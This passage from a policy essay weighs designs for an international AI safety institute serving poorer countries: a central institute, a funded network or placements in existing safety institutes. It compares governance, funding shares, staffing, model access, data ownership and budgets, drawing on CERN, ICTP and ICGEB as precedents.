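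### What have people proposed?

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines the two bodies most relevant here. Several of its eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they understood the companies' concerns and probably shared some of them.

The AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues would be a large laboratory modeled on CERN and ITER, the international fusion reactor in France. It would have its own compute and engineers, leading experts from around the world, and access to companies' models by agreement. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil-society groups to start it, and wanted a broad membership in the long run. Poorer states could use its published safety results, and members might share ownership of commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. But because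 the laboratory would hire leading experts, it would at first employ few people from countries that lack them.

The Frontier AI Collaborative is aimed more directly at poorer states. Governments and companies would buy or develop advanced AI systems together and distribute them, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, negotiates bulk contracts for low-income countries. ICTP and ICGEB, by contrast, train researchers. Ho and colleagues thought that without the Collaborative, companies might neglect some languages, charge too much, or refuse the deep access that local developers need. They also doubted that it would be a good way to spend development money, because many countries lack the education and infrastructure to use the systems. And since the same systems can be dangerous, it might have to exclude some states or admit only those that accept safety rules.

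The phrase "CERN for AI" covers several different plans. A Chatham House essay uses it for a laboratory that studies safety, and suggests that the laboratory could involve researchers from countries short of compute. Brundage, one of Ho's co-authors, uses it in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* for a body that would build AI for global civilian uses and eventually become the leading developer. He admits that the idea has a low "policy readiness level". *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes starting with EU states, their close neighbours and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries might join later in a lower tier, which would protect sensitive technology. Under this plan, a poorer state could expect to wait before getting something like associate membership of CERN.

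Other plans are for middle powers, meaning fairly rich or large countries that are not leading AI developers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers" develop advanced AI together, and cites CERN and Airbus as precedents. According to Uppsala University (2026), without such a partnership these countries have to depend on foreign systems or limit their use of AI and risk falling behind. The partners would pool compute, energy, talent and data. *Why India may need a middle-power AI alliance to secure digital sovereignty* (2026), by the journalist Punam Singh, reports a similar argument for India.

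Middle powers and the poorest states share the problem of being outside the small group that leads in AI. According to Digital Watch, the Kenyan envoy Thigo said that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies". But a partnership that pools money and chips will mostly recruit members that have some. India could bring data and engineers, while Togo or Malawi would have much less to bargain with.

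Campaigners and researchers have also made proposals specifically for the Global South:

- Encode Justice (2025), a youth advocacy group, wanted new AI safety institutes there, with fellowships and partnerships between institutions.
- Aguirre and Tegmark (2026), who lead the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked India to help set up joint evaluation of the most dangerous AI abilities.
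- NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a common framework for testing frontier models, which governments would develop through the UN.

Aguirre and Tegmark's request stands out because most work in poorer countries concerns everyday harms. None of the three would give a university in a poorer country a laboratory or a salary on its own.

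In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). By 21 September it had been signed by the president of the European Commission and by leaders and ministers of 20 countries, including Kenya and South Africa but none in Latin America or South Asia. The signatories want every region to have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, and they asked UN members to explore a new international institution that would set standards and help to verify compliance. That institution would be more a regulator than a research institute, and it would need the governments that host the main companies, whereas a research institute could begin without the United States or China. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to lead on global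 safeguards, but only with both of those countries on board.

### One site, two or a network?

ICTP shows the value of a single site, where students, visitors and senior scientists meet every day. AI researchers can use distant chips over the internet, so an AI institute needs a shared building less than CERN does, and its site would exist mainly to bring people together. But one city gets most of the benefit of a single site, as Trieste has from ICTP.

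Having two sites gave ICGEB a second government with a reason to keep it going, but two full sites would be hard to run on ICTP's budget. Splitting ICTP's 47 core researchers evenly between two sites would make two rather small institutes, each with its own managers, buildings and security.

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, prefers many national and regional centres with common methods. He points to the response to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disrupted large parts of the internet in 1988. Governments, companies and universities set up their own incident-response teams, and in 1990 a forum began to connect them without a central authority. In the same way, he argues, a test in London should be comparable with one in Nairobi, and news of a flaw found in one country should reach the others.

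He is right that local centres will notice different things. Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Language Hub, said at the Indian summit that a farming-advice tool that speaks in a male voice could increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality. A laboratory in Trieste or London would be unlikely to test for that.

McConnell's objection to a gene-technology network still applies because few poorer countries have an AI safety group to connect. A common fund would have to create groups as well as connect them.

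### Who votes?

At CERN and ICGEB, each member has one vote. CGIAR ties seats and contested votes to money, and ICTP leaves decisions to a small committee of its owners. The Chatham House essay recommends CERN's council as a way to prevent capture by companies or any single state. Each CERN member sends two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists, who share the vote. A country with no AI specialists could still send a good epidemiologist or linguist as its scientific delegate.

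Equal votes become awkward when contributions are very unequal. Under the UN's current shares, the United States and China would together pay 42% of the budget but have two of as many as 193 votes. Large payers that keep losing votes can remain members and move their money into earmarked projects, as CGIAR's donors have done.

CGIAR's two-thirds rule on contributions protects large payers, but it would be useless in an institute where the host pays 85%, because the host could block any decision and would meet the threshold alone.

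An AI safety institute might work better if states voted equally on membership, the director and the rules for data, while a scientific council with a fixed share of members from poorer countries chose the research. No member's contribution would rise without its consent, which is already ICTP's rule. This combination is an inference from the older institutes, none of which has tried all of it. An unhappy government could still pay less, but it would have fewer reasons to do so.

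### Where does the core money come from?

ICTP spends about $27 million a year, which is a realistic budget for a new institute. States could share this cost using the UN's scale of assessments, which the General Assembly sets every three years. The scale is based mainly on national income, with reductions for debt and low income per person. For 2025 to 2027, each state's share is between 0.001% and 22%, and the states the UN classes as least developed pay at most 0.01%.

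The table applies those shares to $27 million. The third column shows the amounts if every UN member joins, and the fourth shows them if all join except the United States and China. In the last column, a host pays 85% and the others divide the remaining $4.05 million. Their proportions would change slightly depending on the host.

| Member | UN share | All join | Without the US and China | Host pays 85% |
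|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at the floor | 0.001% | $270 | $470 | $40 |
| Least developed country at its cap | 0.01% | $2,700 | $4,700 | $400 |
| India | 1.106% | $299,000 | $515,000 | $45,000 |
| Brazil | 1.411% | $381,000 | $657,000 | $57,000 |
| Germany | 5.692% | $1.54m | $2.65m | $231,000 |
| United States, at the ceiling | 22% | $5.94m | does not join | $891,000 |

The cost of membership would not keep any country out. Even without the two largest payers, India would owe far less than it pays CERN, and a least developed country would owe less than the cost of sending a delegation to one meeting. Forty such countries paying $2,700 each would provide 0.4% of the budget.

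Tiny contributions may be a weakness. The scholarship fund that icipe manages shows that some African governments will pay much more than the UN scale requires when their own citizens can benefit. CERN's minimum payment would be too high for most poor states, so a minimum between that and the UN's floor seems sensible. If 40 poorer members each gave $50,000 a year, partly in staff time or test data, they would supply $2 million, or 7% of the budget. That is still a small share, but it would give their ministers a reason to ask what the money had achieved.

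Host funding is faster to arrange because one government can decide alone, and it can last for decades, as it has at ICTP. But it makes the institute dependent on that government. If the host left, every other member's contribution would have to rise nearly sevenfold to keep the institute the same size.

Governments may not agree to compulsory shares. The UN's work on paying for AI training and capacity has looked at voluntary options, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a plan for a UN-centred system written largely by Chinese institutions. ICGEB began with voluntary funding, which made it hard to plan. Foundations could help at the start. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million for work on how middle powers can make AI safer, mostly in grants of $100,000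 to $2 million. The full $10 million would fund an institute of this size for about four months.

### Who works there, and for how long?

The institute could offer five-year contracts like ICTP's, short visits, or joint posts with universities in members' own countries. Five-year contracts attract good people and let them finish difficult work, but they raise the same dilemma ICTP faced over hiring scientists away from the countries it serves.

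Joint posts would avoid some of this. A lecturer in Dakar might spend four months a year at the institute and eight at home, with the institute paying a third of her salary and the cost of a small research group. She would keep teaching, so her students would learn from someone who does current research. She would also keep her job and a working group at home, and having both seems to explain Uppsala's good results.

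Where a country has no post to share, the institute could pay for a new one for five years if the university or ministry promised to take it over afterwards. Relying on such promises is risky, as the Ugandan policy unit found when World Bank support ended, so the institute should expect to lose some of these posts.

Ho and colleagues also suggested dual appointments, but their purpose was to keep the Safety Project from drawing safety researchers away from AI companies. The researchers would keep their company jobs while advising the project or working on it part-time. Company staff could teach a great deal at an institute for poorer states, but they should not decide which results it publishes, since many of those results would concern their employers' products.

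The more the institute pays each researcher, the fewer it can hire. If a researcher costs $180,000 a year, including pension, insurance and relocation, 50 researchers cost $9 million a year. At $300,000 each, which is closer to what AI companies pay, they would cost $15 million, and the extra $6 million would have to come out of the budget for compute, visits or training.

### Which models can researchers use?

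Ho and colleagues pointed out that even research on a model's inner workings may not need the newest model. An institute could therefore do much of its work on open-weight models and commercial products without asking any company for special treatment.

Testing unreleased models is much harder to arrange. The Chatham House essay suggests a central institute could negotiate access on behalf of many researchers. Komaitis proposes accrediting institutions that show they have the skill and security to handle frontier systems, then giving them controlled access. The signatories of the September call want companies to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks, but they left open who would decide which evaluators are qualified.

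Security is the main obstacle. A researcher with deep access might copy a model's parameters or learn how to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues suggested restricting the Safety Project's membership and keeping some information from some staff. Those measures would reassure companies, but they could easily exclude the countries this institute is meant to include. Accreditation is fairer in principle, although a university in a poor country might fail because it lacks a secure building. The institute could pay for one secure facility that researchers from every member state could use.

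Members might also get more access by buying together, since companies already want their business. A single health ministry has little influence over a large AI company, but twenty ministries that bought software for their hospitals and schools under one contract could require the seller to let the institute test it first. This would apply to products but not to unreleased models, and nobody seems to have tried it for AI safety.

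An institute would do better to start with what anyone can study and apply for access to unreleased models once it had a record of careful work. If it waited for that access before opening, it might wait for years.

### Who owns the data?

Tests for local dangers need local material, such as patients' questions, police reports of fraud, and transcripts of conversations with chatbots. The institute could own this material, publish it, or leave it with the people and organisations that supplied it. H3Africa compromised by sharing data but making outsiders wait before publishing research based on it.

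That delay suited genetics better than it would suit AI safety research. If a team in Kampala finds that a chatbot gives women dangerous advice during labour, the developer and the health ministry should know the same day. Warnings would go out immediately, but the data would stay protected for a year or two so that the team could still publish first.

A good test score means little once a developer has trained a model on the questions. The Trusted AI Commons, an initiative from the Indian summit, is a repository of tools, tests and good practice, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026). An institute should share its testing methods openly, but keep some of the questions in each language private and replace them regularly.

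Countries can share reports of harm more easily if they describe harm in the same way. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends starting with common terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and methods for testing in many languages, with 2027 as the target, an idea it credits to Costa Rica. Hospitals could keep the medical records and send only a coded description of what went wrong. Xinhua reported that António Guterres made a similar case in Barbados, saying openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another.

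When records stay at home, outsiders can't check the results based on them, but visiting researchers could examine the data on the owner's premises. Hosting them might burden a small team, so the common budget should pay for the extra work.

### Three designs on one budget

The table shows what $27 million a year might buy. The prices and staff numbers are assumptions, partly guided by ICTP's size and earlier grants to universities. The third design costs less because only a limited number of institutes could take visitors.

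| Yearly spending | Central institute with visiting associates | Network with a common fund | Associate places in national institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central staff | $13.5m | $1.5m | $0.6m |
| Visits and placements | $3.0m | $1.0m | $3.6m |
| Research groups in members' own countries | none | $16.0m | $1.8m |
| Compute | $5.0m | $5.0m | from the hosts |
| Courses and joint tests | $2.5m | $1.5m | none |
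| Buildings, security, evaluation, reserve | $3.0m | $2.0m | from the hosts |
| **Total** | **$27.0m** | **$27.0m** | **$6.0m** |

The central institute would have 50 researchers at $180,000 each and 50 support staff at $90,000. The 200 associates would keep their posts at home and come for three months a year, at $15,000 each for travel and living costs. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, $5 million would cover about 230 chips all year, enough for many experiments on open-weight models.

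The network would give 32 groups about $500,000 a year each, the size of the grants that American universities received to train African AIDS researchers. Each group might employ five people. The groups should take turns using the chips, because an even split would leave each group with seven. If each chip had 200 gigabytes of memory, seven would hold Kimi K3 with no memory to spare.

In the third design, 60 visitors a year would each spend six months at an existing AI safety institute, such as those in Britain, Singapore, Japan or Canada. Each place would cost $60,000 for living costs, a replacement teacher at home and a supervision fee. Another $30,000 would go to the visitor's home department to continue the work. If the International Network's ten members shared the visitors equally, each would host three at a time. A budget of $27 million could pay for 270 places, but each member would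 then host about 13 visitors at a time, probably more than it could supervise.

The central institute would support about 100 researchers at a time, half of them associates, at $270,000 each. The network would support 160 at about $169,000 each, and the placements would support 30 at $200,000 each. These figures leave out the research that associates do at home for the rest of the year, so they make the central institute and the placements look somewhat worse than they are.

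### How the three compare

An asterisk marks a judgement with no close precedent behind it.

| | Central institute | Network with a common fund | Places in national institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start | Four to six years, as in Trieste | One to two years* | Under a year once hosts agree* |
| Influence for poorer states | Votes on the board, but a strong host | Their own groups choose the research* | None over the host's programme |
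| Contact with frontier testing | Depends on agreements with companies | Little at first* | The closest of the three* |
| People working at home afterwards | Most associates, fewer of the long-term staff* | Nearly all, as with Uppsala's locally trained doctorates | Fewer than Uppsala's sandwich students* |
| Most likely failure | The host loses interest | Weak groups, or members that don't pay | Hosts keep visitors away from sensitive work* |

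The central institute could start faster than the table suggests if governments avoided a dispute like ICGEB's over the site and first set it up, as ICGEB was, as a project of an existing UN body. Ho and colleagues argue that when setting standards, a small group can act first on urgent risks, while broad membership matters more for lasting agreement. The danger is that the early members write the rules and poorer states join later, having had no say in them.

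The network could start sooner because it needs no treaty or building. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI went from first conversations to launch in a few months, though it began with existing organisations and has no common fund. According to Digital Futures Lab, it hopes to publish a report on AI safety in the Global South before the next AI summit, in Switzerland in 2027. For a network that makes grants, governments would have to agree on who holds the money and how groups apply for it. The first groups would probably come from India, Brazil, Kenya and South Africa. Reserving about a third of the grants for countries without a group would spread the benefits, but it would also mean funding some weaker proposals.

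The network should lose the fewest people because almost everyone in it would work in their own country from the beginning, and Uppsala's locally trained doctoral graduates suggest that this helps. But companies can recruit across borders and offer remote work, and Uppsala's mathematicians and physicists faced less of this competition.

The placements would start fastest and teach what the other designs couldn't, because their hosts already test models. They also depend most on other governments' goodwill. British staff may see unreleased models under agreements that don't cover a visitor from Ghana, who could then spend six months on work she might have done in Accra. The hosts should therefore list the projects open to visitors before anyone applies.

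Placements probably also carry the greatest risk of brain drain. Most of Uppsala's sandwich students ended up back in their home countries, but placements in London or San Francisco would put associates near companies that pay several times a lecturer's salary. Grants that begin only after the associate returns would help. A strict duty to return would probably be unnecessary for associates who already have posts at home.

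Governments could also combine the last two designs. A $27 million budget would cover $6 million for the placements and a network of about 20 groups instead of 32, and those groups would have jobs for returning associates. Their researchers would still lack a place like Trieste, where people from many countries work side by side for months. A school of six or eight weeks, held in a different member country each year, might provide some of that for much less than a permanent building would cost.
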